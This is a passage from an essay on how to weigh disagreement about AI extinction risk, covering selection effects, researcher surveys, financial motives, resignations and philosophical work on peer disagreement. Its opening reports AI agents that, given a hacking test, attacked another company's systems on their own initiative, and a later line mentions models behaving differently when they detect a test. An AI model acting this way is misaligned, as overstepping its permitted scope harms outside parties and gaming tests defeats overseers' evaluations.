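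These findings let readers assess what the two sides said about the incident without having worked at OpenAI or trusting anyone who has. Coxon said that the agents had hacked into outside systems "entirely of their own accord". LeCun said that they had done exactly what their operators asked. Neither description is quite right, because OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, but attacking another company to do well on it was their own idea.

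However, the investigators were there because OpenAI invited them, and an attack on another company is hard to keep secret anyway. Outsiders would learn more from people who could watch routine work and report problems that nobody else had noticed. Amodei proposed something like this in his September essay, which called for including more outside observers (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Anthropic committed to admitting such observers, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

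The pledges were slow to produce anything. Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but gave no starting date, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the BBC a timetable. More than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the companies. An evaluator whom a company selects and can dismiss may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings. TechCentral.ie's column *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* claims that Anthropic had refused to submit its model Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. If that is true, Anthropic was refusing access to one outside evaluator while promising it to others.

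Besides publishing test results, independent evaluators could survey a company's entire staff anonymously, recording each person's seniority, to check both Marks's remark and Wang's impression of her peers. Since an intuition can't be published, they could test it by asking the people who have it to predict what the next model will do and comparing their predictions with those of outsiders who have only public information.

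Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already". Because he said "could", his claim won't be proved wrong if things are still under control then.

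## Discounting people for why they entered the field or who pays them

Even an employee with years of inside access may have formed her opinion of AI risk before she started the job. Sceptics say that safety researchers are worried because few people who weren't worried would want the job. People concerned about AI risk reply that those who find the argument weak go and build AI, so it is no more surprising that builders are calm. Both sides are describing a selection effect, in which a group's opinions reflect who joined it rather than what its members learned there.

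Selection also happens inside companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded to develop AI in a way that avoids catastrophe, and according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* they attracted many employees who share that goal. Anna Wang's impression that her peers at Anthropic agree with Coxon is therefore roughly what we would expect even if none of them had seen anything alarming there.

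A discount for selection satisfies Independence, since you can find out why someone took a job without settling whether AI is dangerous. We can use simple arithmetic to estimate how large the discount might be.

### A thousand students

Suppose 1,000 students hear the core argument. 300 of them find it persuasive if the risk is real, and 200 do if it isn't, because bad arguments also persuade people. In either case, 20% of the persuaded students and 1% of the rest go into safety work.

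If the risk is real, 60 concerned people and 7 unconcerned people join the field, so about 90% are concerned. If it isn't, 40 concerned people and 8 unconcerned people join, so about 83% are concerned. Most members would be concerned in both cases.

A safety researcher is only about 1.07 times as likely to be concerned if the risk is real as if it isn't. For a student picked at random, this likelihood ratio is 1.5. Someone who started with a 10% estimate of the risk should move to about 10.7% on learning that the researcher is concerned and to 14.3% on learning that the student is, even though the researcher knows far more about the subject.

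The same reasoning applies to builders. Suppose that 20% of the unpersuaded students and 5% of the persuaded ones go into building AI. Then 90% of builders are calm if the risk is real and 94% if it isn't, so one builder's calm is also very weak evidence that the risk isn't real.

| Who gives the opinion | How common it is if the risk is real | How common it is if not | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
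| Worried student | 30% | 20% | 1.5 for the risk |
| Worried safety researcher | 90% | 83% | 1.07 for the risk |
| Calm builder | 90% | 94% | 1.04 against it |
| Worried builder | 10% | 6% | 1.6 for the risk |
| Calm safety researcher | 10% | 17% | 1.6 against it |

The most informative people are those whose opinion is unusual in their own group. These numbers are invented, and typical members' opinions would be worth more if the selection were weaker. But anyone who dismisses safety researchers' worry as a selection effect should also dismiss most of the builders' calm.

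### What selection leaves intact

The students' opinions did contain information about the risk, and most of it is reflected in how many of them entered the field. If the risk is real, 67 students enter safety work, compared with 48 if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.4. Multiplying 1.4 by 1.07 gives the original 1.5. In practice, we can't learn much from the size of the field, because nobody knows how many people would have joined if the argument were bad. The number also depends on salaries, donors and recent bestsellers.

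People who change their minds after joining a field are more informative. Hinton chose neural networks decades before he worried about AI risk, so he cannot have entered the field because of the argument for worry. A safety researcher who came to think the argument weak would be just as informative, but she might well leave the field, and then nobody would count her as a safety researcher.

Counting converts is also misleading unless one compares the rates of conversion in each direction. Suppose that 5% of each group in the field with 60 concerned members and 7 unconcerned ones changed their minds at random. On average, about nine people would stop worrying for every one who started, even though nobody had learned anything.

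Researchers' findings can also be valuable whatever their reasons for joining the field. If a worried researcher shows that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a sceptic can repeat the experiment. But people's reasons for joining still influence which experiments they run. A field full of worried people will probably look harder for alarming behaviour than for reassuring behaviour, so a reader should ask how many tests they tried before one showed something alarming.

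Selection also affects which arguments are found and spread, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out in a 2023 post about his doubts on AI risk. People who already believe in the risk have a reason to look for new arguments for it and pass them on, while people who find the subject unconvincing usually move on to something else. If twenty people look for arguments for worrying and two look for arguments against, and each finds one plausible argument a year, after five years a newcomer will meet a hundred arguments for worrying and ten against.

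When one side has produced more arguments than the other, neither counting the arguments nor comparing the best on each side is a fair test. The best of a hundred will tend to look better than the best of ten, even if the two sides' arguments are equally good on average. One remedy is to pay people to look for the missing arguments. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, did something like this in 2023 with an essay contest open to arguments on either side.

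### The comparison with philosophy of religion

Philosophers have argued about a similar case for years. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed the profession in 2009, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, against about 15% of philosophers overall. The specialists know the arguments best, so a believer might say that expertise leads to belief. Most other philosophers suspect that religious people are more likely to choose the subject.

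Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols were harsher in a 2013 article, arguing that the philosophy of religion is too partisan, polemical and narrow. They blamed cognitive biases and the influence of groups on their members. In their view, these influences continue after people enter the field, because members of a religious community have emotional and social reasons to keep defending its beliefs.

Helen De Cruz surveyed about 800 philosophers and analysed the results with Johan De Smedt. Believers rated the standard arguments for God's existence more highly than atheists did. In a separate study, she asked philosophers of religion how their upbringing and education had shaped their work. She concluded that these factors definitely influence their views, and that this should probably worry us.

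A sceptic about AI risk can fairly say that safety research is in the same position. The main difference is how people enter the field. Most religious philosophers believed in God before they encountered a philosophical argument for God's existence, often since childhood, so their presence in the field is little evidence of how good the arguments are. Hardly anyone fears instrumental convergence from childhood, and many safety researchers joined because the argument persuaded them, as in the example of the students. Their reaction was at least some evidence of the argument's quality before selection made it hard to see.

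### Asking researchers who did not choose safety work

The best way to avoid this problem is to ask people who entered AI for other reasons. AI Impacts has tried to do this since 2016 by surveying researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (December 2024), the median respondent put the risk at 10%.

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the sample for an AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Of those who answered a version of the extinction question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

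These researchers are closer to the random student than safety researchers are, but they still chose to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could bias the answers in either direction, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful has already accepted the first step of the core argument. Portfolio adds that people at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

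A more familiar worry is the low response rate. The roughly 760 people who gave at least 10% were less than 4% of those invited, so the response rate alone doesn't rule out that most researchers think the risk is tiny. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which is mainly about the 2023 survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

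Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". Their median in 2023 was 5%, the same as the whole sample's, so worried volunteers cannot have produced that figure. But people who have scarcely thought about a question are not obviously worth consulting on it. Their answers do show that working in AI doesn't make people dismiss the risk, which is Grace's main conclusion. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable.

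*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of people who attended an event at Harvard University. Before it began, their average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the paper also suggests that worried people were more likely to attend.

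Earlier editions of the AI Impacts survey are now mainly useful for showing change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and the median on the main extinction question was still 5% in 2023. It rose to 10% in the latest edition, but people like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double a median. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a slightly different mix of people might account for part of the change.

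The wording of a survey question may matter even more than who responds. RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from a British research programme on responsible AI, describes a survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, though more mentioned control or alignment. Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible, because someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of respondents found AI-assisted misinformation a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

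### Does thinking about the risk make people worry?

If studying the argument makes people more concerned, sceptics who haven't studied it should take notice. In 2023, AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had thought about it less. Concerned people can read this as evidence that studying the argument raises concern, but it fits equally well with people who were already concerned choosing to think about it more.

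In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 40 find the risk worrying when they first hear of it. Half of those 40 go on to read more, but only a quarter of the other 60 do. That makes 20 worried readers and 15 calm ones. Even if reading changes nobody's mind, 57% of the readers are worried, compared with 31% of those who read nothing further. A third factor could also produce this correlation. Expecting rapid progress in AI, for example, may lead someone both to read more about the risk and to worry more.

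In 2023, people who had thought a great deal about the argument differed only slightly from their colleagues in how worried they were. This counts against the theory that studying the argument reliably convinces people, which predicts that they would be far more worried, and the theory that study reliably exposes it as nonsense, which predicts that they would be less worried. Study may convince some people and lead others to reject the argument, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

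The same ambiguity affects comparisons between workplaces. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, than researchers at the leading AI companies were. Company researchers may have seen evidence for it at work, or people who expect it may prefer to work where they think it will happen.

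Researchers need to follow the same people over time to separate learning from selection. The Harvard survey did this on a small scale, with the audience answering questions before and after the event. Any change in their answers could not be due to who turned up, though people who choose to attend may be unusually open to persuasion. In a stronger design, AI researchers would be randomly assigned to study either the best case for worry or the best case against it, and questioned again a year later.

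### Money, fame and the marketing charge

People also attribute their opponents' views to what those opponents stand to gain. Critics often complain that AI companies' warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Coxon tried to preempt this complaint in the thread announcing his resignation, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post that Zeteo reproduces.

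Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, gives a better reason than Coxon's word to doubt the charge. Politicians had used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. If the warnings were marketing, the newsletter concludes, they were "a massive failure". But this only shows that the warnings are bad for the companies. The newsletter notes that people who speak out may themselves gain podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a lobby group, but adds that this doesn't make the warnings false.

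Before discounting someone's view because of an interest, a reader has to know which way that interest might bias it. An employee with shares in an AI company loses money if her warning about AI leads to a pause. She might gain if it impresses investors, or if it leads to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. LeCun runs an AI company that strict regulation could hurt, while many risk theorists live on grants from donors who worry about AI. Ignoring everyone with a stake would leave few informed people to listen to.

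The prospect of fame is a reason to discount what people say to the extent that it would lead them to say things they don't believe. Suppose that half the employees who think AI could kill everyone would say so in public, and that 5% of those who don't think so would say it too. Employees who believe the warning are then ten times as likely to give it as those who don't. If the prospect of fame raises the 5% to 25%, they are only twice as likely, so the warning is still evidence of sincerity, but much weaker.

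AI Impacts has been accused of wanting to please its funders. Grace replies that she has little incentive to distort the results because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents about $50 each to reduce bias. Readers can look up the questions and see whether the wording pushes people towards alarming answers, so they needn't rely on her good intentions.

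People on the political right also accused Coxon of being a plant, meant to scare lawmakers into restricting the industry. The Washington Post, quoted by the blog Althouse, described this as an accusation "with little evidence" and reported that Coxon said he hadn't worked with any organization to promote his announcement before posting it. The blogger looked for loopholes in the words "work", "organizations" and "before". Any denial specific enough to check will have such loopholes, so finding them does very little to show that Coxon was a plant.

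One of the blog's readers made the better point that people in a coordinated campaign may well believe what they say. Coordination would mean that the people who repeated Coxon's warning were not independent witnesses, but it wouldn't show that he was lying. Even if he were proven to be a plant, he could still be right about AI.

### Costly signals

One way to tell whether people mean what they say is to look at what they give up for it. A costly signal is a sacrifice that someone would be unlikely to make without the belief or commitment it expresses. Leaving a well-paid job over a risk is better evidence of sincerity than posting a warning about it, because the person usually gives up more.

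Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind is a good example, though he did not leave over extinction risk. He resigned after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini AI for any lawful purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that he spent months testing his hope that someone powerful would refuse, and that the company's leaders let his proposal for safeguards wither.

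Turner contrasts this with a 2018 pledge in which DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google signed the Pentagon deal, and both men stayed. Hassabis said that nothing had changed about the company's principles. Turner calls that false, because Hassabis had co-written the post that removed the weapons ban from those principles. Signing the pledge required little sacrifice in 2018, so it was not strong evidence of what the signatories would do once keeping it became difficult. A commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* concluded that one should notice when people signal moral principle at "zero cost".

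People's reasons for leaving can be unclear too. When Dean later left, Turner wrote that he was now honouring his pledge, whether or not the deal was the reason. People may resign on principle, for a better offer, or for both reasons, and how much they give up depends on their other options. A well-known AI researcher who can find another job in a week gives up less than a junior colleague whose visa depends on her employer.

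Staying in a job is also a poor guide to what someone believes. In interviews described by SMARTmania, Neel Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Nanda's decision to stay doesn't show that he is less worried than Ladish.

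Turner's resignation is evidence that he cares about military uses of AI and surveillance. It isn't direct evidence that AI will kill everyone, but it makes him somewhat more credible when he says that many of his former colleagues feared they were building something that could. His grievance against the company counts against his credibility. He is careful about the limits of his testimony, and in another copy of the essay he tells readers that they can't verify his account of private conversations and should "weight" it accordingly.

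Even conclusive proof of sincerity would not reduce the selection effect. If a safety researcher gave up everything she owned to prove that she was worried, a reader could be certain of her concern. But in the example of the students, that concern would still have a likelihood ratio of only 1.07, because nearly all safety researchers are worried whether or not the risk is real.

### Testimony and arguments

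Motives matter when a listener has to take someone's word. Hubinger hasn't published a calculation that others could use to check his figure of more than 10%, so it is reasonable to ask what might have led him to it. But Russell's inequality about the coffee robot follows from its assumptions by simple algebra, so its validity doesn't depend on his motives or on who pays him.

Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. That is good advice when she describes an unpublished test result, but her salary doesn't affect the validity of an argument that her listeners can follow for themselves.

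Readers take many arguments about AI risk partly on trust. Few have time to check every step of a long book, so they rely on its author not to have hidden a weak premise or left out inconvenient evidence. The author's interests are then a good reason to check more carefully, or to ask a well-informed opponent what the book leaves out, but they don't show which step is wrong.

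## When a discount is legitimate and when it is circular

Someone who has checked an argument for herself may start judging other people by whether they accept it. She believes that everyone who understands AI risk accepts the core argument. When she meets a well-read critic who rejects it, she decides that he can't have understood it. No critic could ever be a counterexample to her belief, because she treats disagreement as proof that someone doesn't understand.

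An astrologer can use the same method by saying that anyone who rejects astrology has never truly understood it. A sceptic about AI risk can use it too, by claiming that no serious researcher worries about extinction and no longer counting Hinton as serious once he starts to worry.

Few people assume that everyone who rejects the core argument has misunderstood it, but a milder version of this mistake can still bias an estimate of informed opinion. Suppose 100 people study the argument and understand it equally well. Forty accept it and sixty reject it. An examiner who believes the argument then tests their understanding, and she wrongly fails half of those who reject it because their answers seem to her to miss the point. That leaves forty believers and thirty sceptics, so she reports that 57% of the people who understand the argument accept it, when the true figure is 40%.

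Disagreement can be a good sign of misunderstanding when a proof is short and conclusive. If someone says that seven times eight is 54, we can conclude that she has made a mistake without asking about her education. But the core argument has five steps, and informed people disagree about how probable each one is, so rejecting a step is not in itself a good sign that someone has misunderstood the argument.

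### Ann and Beth

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends a version of conciliationism called the equal weight view. On this view, when an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance of being right that you would have given yourself beforehand in a disagreement of that sort.

Elga argues for this with an example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that he was right. After a hundred disagreements, he would expect to have been right in about seventy. He could then be almost certain that he was the better judge without knowing who won any of the races, which Elga thinks is absurd.

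People have intelligent, well-informed friends who disagree with them about nearly every controversial subject. The equal weight view therefore seems to require them to give up nearly all their controversial opinions, which also seems absurd. Elga answers this objection with the case of Ann and Beth.

Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, and they disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be the one in error if they disagree. She therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer on that question, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same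 weight as her own.

One objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about souls and rights, because Beth disputes those too, and that she should instead treat the whole cluster as one big question and ask which of them is more likely to be right about it. Elga replies that this question has no answer. You can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored the tabloids, because the tabloid stories are a separable part of what you know about her, but you can't say what you would think of her if you ignored the existence of the Earth. Similarly, if Ann sets aside most of her ethics and politics, too little remains to give her any definite opinion of Beth's judgement. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether mathematical ability helps with ethics also depends on Ann's ethical views.

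The two sides in the AI dispute have a similar problem. They disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity, how much an abstract argument can show, and which disciplines are relevant. Someone who set aside her views on these questions might have no idea whether an engineer or a philosopher was the better judge of extinction risk.

But if Ann has no neutral opinion of Beth, as Elga argues, she also has no neutral reason to think that she is the better judge. Elga also limits his reply to very deep disagreements. If Ann and Beth shared much of their outlook and differed only about abortion and a few related issues, Ann might have to treat Beth as a peer or nearly one.

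The concerned and the sceptics mostly resemble this milder pair. They accept the same physics and arithmetic, know roughly how developers train language models, and can usually agree afterwards on whether a model passed a test. In their argument about the coffee robot, LeCun accepted Russell's point that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead. It is hard to believe that two computer scientists with this much in common have no neutral way to assess each other.

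### How much must you set aside?

Christensen doubts that even Ann has as little neutral information as Elga supposes. She still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments. He thinks the pressure to change one's mind weakens gradually as two people disagree about more things, because they have less common ground for assessing each other.

Christensen prefers a rule under which you move towards someone's opinion only to the extent that you have good neutral reasons to think they are as well placed as you are. He considers an extreme case in which a man in an aluminium foil hat tells you that most people are deluded. The man says he has just seen Elvis's image in his waffle, and that Elvis told him only people with foil hats can think straight. He disputes nearly everything you could use to show that he is unreliable. If you had to move towards anyone you couldn't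 show on neutral grounds to be a worse judge than you, you would have to move towards him. Under Christensen's rule you can keep your opinions, because you have no good neutral reasons to think he is as well placed as you are.

This rule lets people dismiss cranks, but it doesn't let LeCun and Hinton ignore each other. Each has excellent neutral reasons to respect the other, including their shared Turing Award and decades of published work. Those reasons concern machine learning, so they may not carry over fully to forecasts of extinction, but they are enough to keep either man from dismissing the other outright.

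Independence would be too easy to satisfy if it only stopped people from mentioning the final conclusion. In Christensen's restaurant example, one diner could say that each share was $42.87 before rounding, so his friend's answer of $45 must be wrong. He would be relying on the calculation that led to his own answer, $43, even though he hadn't mentioned that answer. Similarly, someone who dismisses a sceptic for denying instrumental convergence relies on a disputed step in the argument for extinction risk, even without mentioning extinction.

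If the friend agrees that the figure before rounding was $42.87 and still says $45, the diner may use the agreed figure as a reason to discount her answer. Christensen tentatively suggests that people need to set aside only the reasoning that is in dispute. On this approach, Russell may hold LeCun to what LeCun accepted about the coffee robot, but Russell can't assume that developers will give powerful machines bad objectives, because LeCun denies that they will.

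Philosophers haven't found a formulation of Independence that settles every such case. In *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen admits that existing versions tend to be vague or ambiguous and that making one precise is tricky. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to his earlier version and proposes a revised one that leaves room to hold firm. The disagreement is about where to draw the line between legitimate and circular discounts, but anyone who accepts a principle of this kind would call "He is wrong about this, so he is a poor judge of this" circular.

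### When disagreement counts against a person

People's beliefs can be a sign of how good their judgment is. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you will probably trust him less about geography before you hear his reasons. Even Elga, who normally defers to his weather forecaster, would decide she was crazy if she predicted a rain of eggplants.

The flat-earther is an easy case partly because neutral evidence against him is plentiful. A flight from Sydney to Santiago takes about 13 hours. On the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre, the cities are more than 25,000 km apart, so the aircraft would have to fly at roughly 2,000 km/h, about twice the speed of an ordinary airliner. Anyone can check the flight time without first deciding what shape the Earth is, but no comparably neutral evidence exists about superhuman machines.

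Finding an opponent's conclusion absurd is weaker evidence against it than it feels. Elga considers two friends splitting the bill for a modest dinner, one of whom arrives at $28 and the other at $280. The first can stay confident, because he would have said in advance that an answer he finds insane is probably wrong. But if he learns that his friend finds $28 equally insane, and that each has had to admit defeat in about half of their past disputes of this sort, he should think the two answers equally likely. The astonishment is also mutual in the AI dispute. Pinker calls most doom scenarios preposterous, and Alexander can't believe that Pinker is still saying so. Because both sides feel this way, the feeling doesn't give either one much reason to discount the other.

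In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly thinks that conciliationists make it too hard to discount someone's opinion. He imagines a seminar in which another student seems sensible at the first meeting. Over the term you often disagree with him, and his arguments and answers to objections seem weak. By the end you no longer consider him a peer, and your only evidence is how he handled the questions on which you disagree. Kelly thinks that this can be reasonable, depending on whether the student's answers really were weak or you were too dogmatic to see their merits.

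The student will not accept your assessment of him. Kelly argues that this doesn't matter, because evidence can be good without persuading the person it counts against. If evidence had to be persuasive to count, a sceptic who refused to accept anything as evidence for anything else would win every argument.

David Enoch, another philosopher, starts from the fact that people can't step outside their own point of view. In *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010), he argues that we cannot and should not treat ourselves as "truthometers", devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth. When you give a flat-earther's opinion less weight, your reason is that the Earth is round, not that you believe it is. You also need your own judgement to assess someone's past record, since you can count her successes only by deciding which of her claims were true.

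Both philosophers may be right about what a person can justifiably believe, but their accounts are much less useful for settling a dispute. Kelly admits that a student may be unable to tell by introspection whether they are being dogmatic or perceptive. If a theorist and a sceptic each follow the advice to discount the other's view when the other has actually reasoned badly, both will probably discount it, and a reader who has not worked through the argument will be unable to tell which of them was justified.

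You can also learn from repeated disagreement without assuming that your own answers are correct. Christensen imagines that you own an almanac that you have good reason to believe is 98% accurate. You think that 99% of other people's almanacs are just as good, but that a careless publisher produced the remaining 1%, which are right only 1% of the time. A stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one fact. If errors are independent, your confidence in that fact should fall from 98% to about 60%. If his almanac then contradicts yours on a second, unrelated fact, the chance that he has one of the bad almanacs rises to about 86%, and your confidence in the first fact recovers to about 93%. Christensen's example has seventeen straight contradictions, which leave practically no doubt that the stranger has a bad almanac.

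People in the AI dispute can rarely reason like this, because their disagreements are related. A sceptic who rejects instrumental convergence will probably also reject high estimates of extinction, the case for a slowdown and most of *AI 2027*. A theorist who counts these as four errors has found about one disagreement. The method also requires a good independent reason to be sure that your own almanac isn't one of the bad ones.

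### Counting one denial once

A simple calculation shows how far disagreement should lower your opinion of someone. Suppose you assign a probability of 0.9 to the claim that AI poses a serious risk. You think a speaker is equally likely to be a reliable judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. He then denies the claim.

In 1,000 such situations, the claim is true in 900. The speaker is reliable in half of those and wrongly denies the claim in 45. In the other half he is guessing, and he denies it in 225. The claim is false in the remaining 100 situations. The speaker is again reliable in half of them and correctly denies the claim in 45. In the other half he is guessing, and he denies it in 25.

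| | Reliable speaker denies it | Guesser denies it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 45 | 225 | 270 |
| Claim false | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Total | 90 | 250 | 340 |

The speaker denies the claim in 340 situations. The claim is true in 270 of them, so your confidence in it should fall from 0.9 to about 0.79. The speaker is reliable in only 90 of the 340, so the chance that he is reliable should fall from 0.5 to about 0.26. Both changes are legitimate, and they come from the same denial.

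You lowered your figure for his reliability to 0.26 only because of his denial, so using that figure to discount the same denial counts one disagreement twice. If you started again at 0.9 and discounted his denial because he is probably a guesser, you would end up at 0.85. Repeating the step would take you to 0.88, and if you kept going you would get back to 0.9, as though he had never spoken. The figure of 0.26 is the right starting point only when he next gives an opinion on an unrelated question.

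An opponent who starts at 0.1 and hears you assert the claim can reason the same way about you. His confidence in the claim rises to 0.21, and he concludes that the chance that you are reliable is only 0.26. The gap between you has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 59, but each of you now thinks the other is probably guessing, even though neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

Consider the case of a bystander who has no opinion about the claim and thinks that you and the speaker are each as likely to be guessing as to be reliable. After hearing you disagree, she would still give the claim a probability of 0.5, but she would lower her probability that you are reliable from 0.5 to about 0.4, and do the same for the speaker. The disagreement is evidence against the reliability of both of you, because two reliable judges seldom disagree. You blame only the speaker because you started out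 giving the claim a probability of 0.9.

Whether the discount is legitimate depends on where the 0.9 came from. If you have kept a record of similar questions and found that claims you held with 90% confidence were true nine times in ten, the figure is a neutral estimate of your reliability, and the calculation gives the same answer as Elga's rule. But if 0.9 only expresses how convincing you find the argument, you have assumed much of what the speaker denies. If you had doubted yourself as much as you doubted the speaker, you would now agree with the bystander.

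Revising both opinions together also avoids a puzzle that Kelly raises for Elga. One person first learns about all of her friend's moral views that she considers mistaken, decides that he isn't a peer, and keeps her own opinions. Another first learns how much she and her friend agree, accepts him as a peer, and then seems forbidden to demote him when she learns of the disagreements. Both end up knowing the same things about their friend. It would be strange if the order in which they learned them made a difference, and it makes none in a calculation that includes both the claim and the friend's reliability.

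### Four tests for a discount

The examples suggest four tests that someone can apply before giving an opponent's opinion less weight.

1. You can state the ground without using the disputed claim or the disputed reasoning for it.
2. The ground bears on how reliable the person is about this question.
3. You apply it to your own side.
4. The size of the discount fits the evidence.

You can apply the neutrality test by asking whether you could have written down your ground for discounting someone before learning what they think. Christensen describes a diner who works out his share with pencil, paper and calculator, checks it several ways, and gets $43 each time. His friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. He can stay confident because he knows that he isn't joking, drugged or going through the motions, and he can't be as sure about her. He could have planned this response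 before he saw the bill. "I will discount anyone who has never read a full statement of the argument" also passes, but "I will discount anyone who read it and wasn't convinced" fails because it depends on what the person concluded.

The relevance test is necessary because intelligent, honest people can still be unreliable about a particular subject. A reason for discounting someone's view, such as their never having trained a model or read Bostrom, can be neutral and still have little to do with the question.

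Applying a ground for discounting to your own side is hard because people seldom notice their own impairments. Christensen imagines taking part in trials of a drug that damages algebraic reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed, and then watching recordings of himself heatedly defending obvious mistakes. If he now takes a pill that has a 50% chance of being the drug, he should trust his algebra much less, even though he feels fine. Someone who believes that selection or money has distorted her opponents' judgement should likewise ask whether something similar has distorted hers, and she can't rule that out just because she feels clear-headed.

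The test of size matters because people often use a good reason for giving an opinion somewhat less weight as an excuse to ignore it. In the numerical example, ignoring the speaker completely would require certainty that he was guessing. Very few facts about a person's career or funding could justify such certainty.

A theorist in this dispute might say, "Nobody who has understood instrumental convergence puts the risk below 10%." This fails the neutrality test if she treats a person's low number as her evidence that he has misunderstood. She could instead say, "He thinks the argument depends on machines having an urge to dominate, and it doesn't." Readers can check that claim. It gives them a reason to discount his opinion on whether machines would seek power, but it does little to discredit his views on whether people could stop them. The theorist must also be willing to discount worried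 people who make the same mistake, such as those who fear AI mainly because they picture it as a would-be dictator.

A sceptical practitioner might say, "She has never trained a model, so her opinion about extinction is worth nothing." His reason doesn't depend on her view of the risk, and it is probably somewhat relevant. He must also apply it to his allies, which would mean giving less weight to Pinker. But his discount is too large. Suppose her lack of practical experience lowers the chance that she is a reliable judge from 50% to 40%. If he starts at 10% and she tells him that the risk is serious, he should move to about 18% instead of 21%. Ignoring her opinion would leave him at 10%.

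An insider might say, "If you had seen what we have seen, you would be frightened too." Whether this justifies discounting other people's views depends on what she means by "seen". If she means test results from an unreleased model, she has a neutral reason to discount people who don't know them, although outsiders can't judge the results' relevance until they learn more. If colleagues saw the same results and stayed calm, she has to give their access as much credit as her own. If she replies that they didn't really see what was in front of them, her argument is circular in the same way as a theorist's claim that anyone who disagrees hasn't understood.

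### When no neutral ground is left

Sometimes every reason a person can think of for trusting or discounting her opponent's judgment depends on something he disputes. She then has no neutral case for either deferring to him or dismissing him. Elga's view gives no definite answer here, and Christensen's rule allows her to hold firm to the extent that she lacks evidence that her opponent is equally well placed. Neither view implies that his disagreement is evidence of incompetence.

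In a 2020 article, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen described how a whole community can get into this position. He distinguished epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from the other side, perhaps because all their friends think alike. In an echo chamber, they may hear from the other side constantly, but they have learned to distrust it. Members must share a set of core beliefs, including beliefs about why outsiders are untrustworthy.

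Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but it can make an echo chamber worse. If a leader has warned members that outsiders will attack them with lies, each attack seems to confirm the warning, and members trust the leader more. They may be reasoning sensibly from what they have learned about whom to trust, so teaching them critical thinking won't necessarily help.

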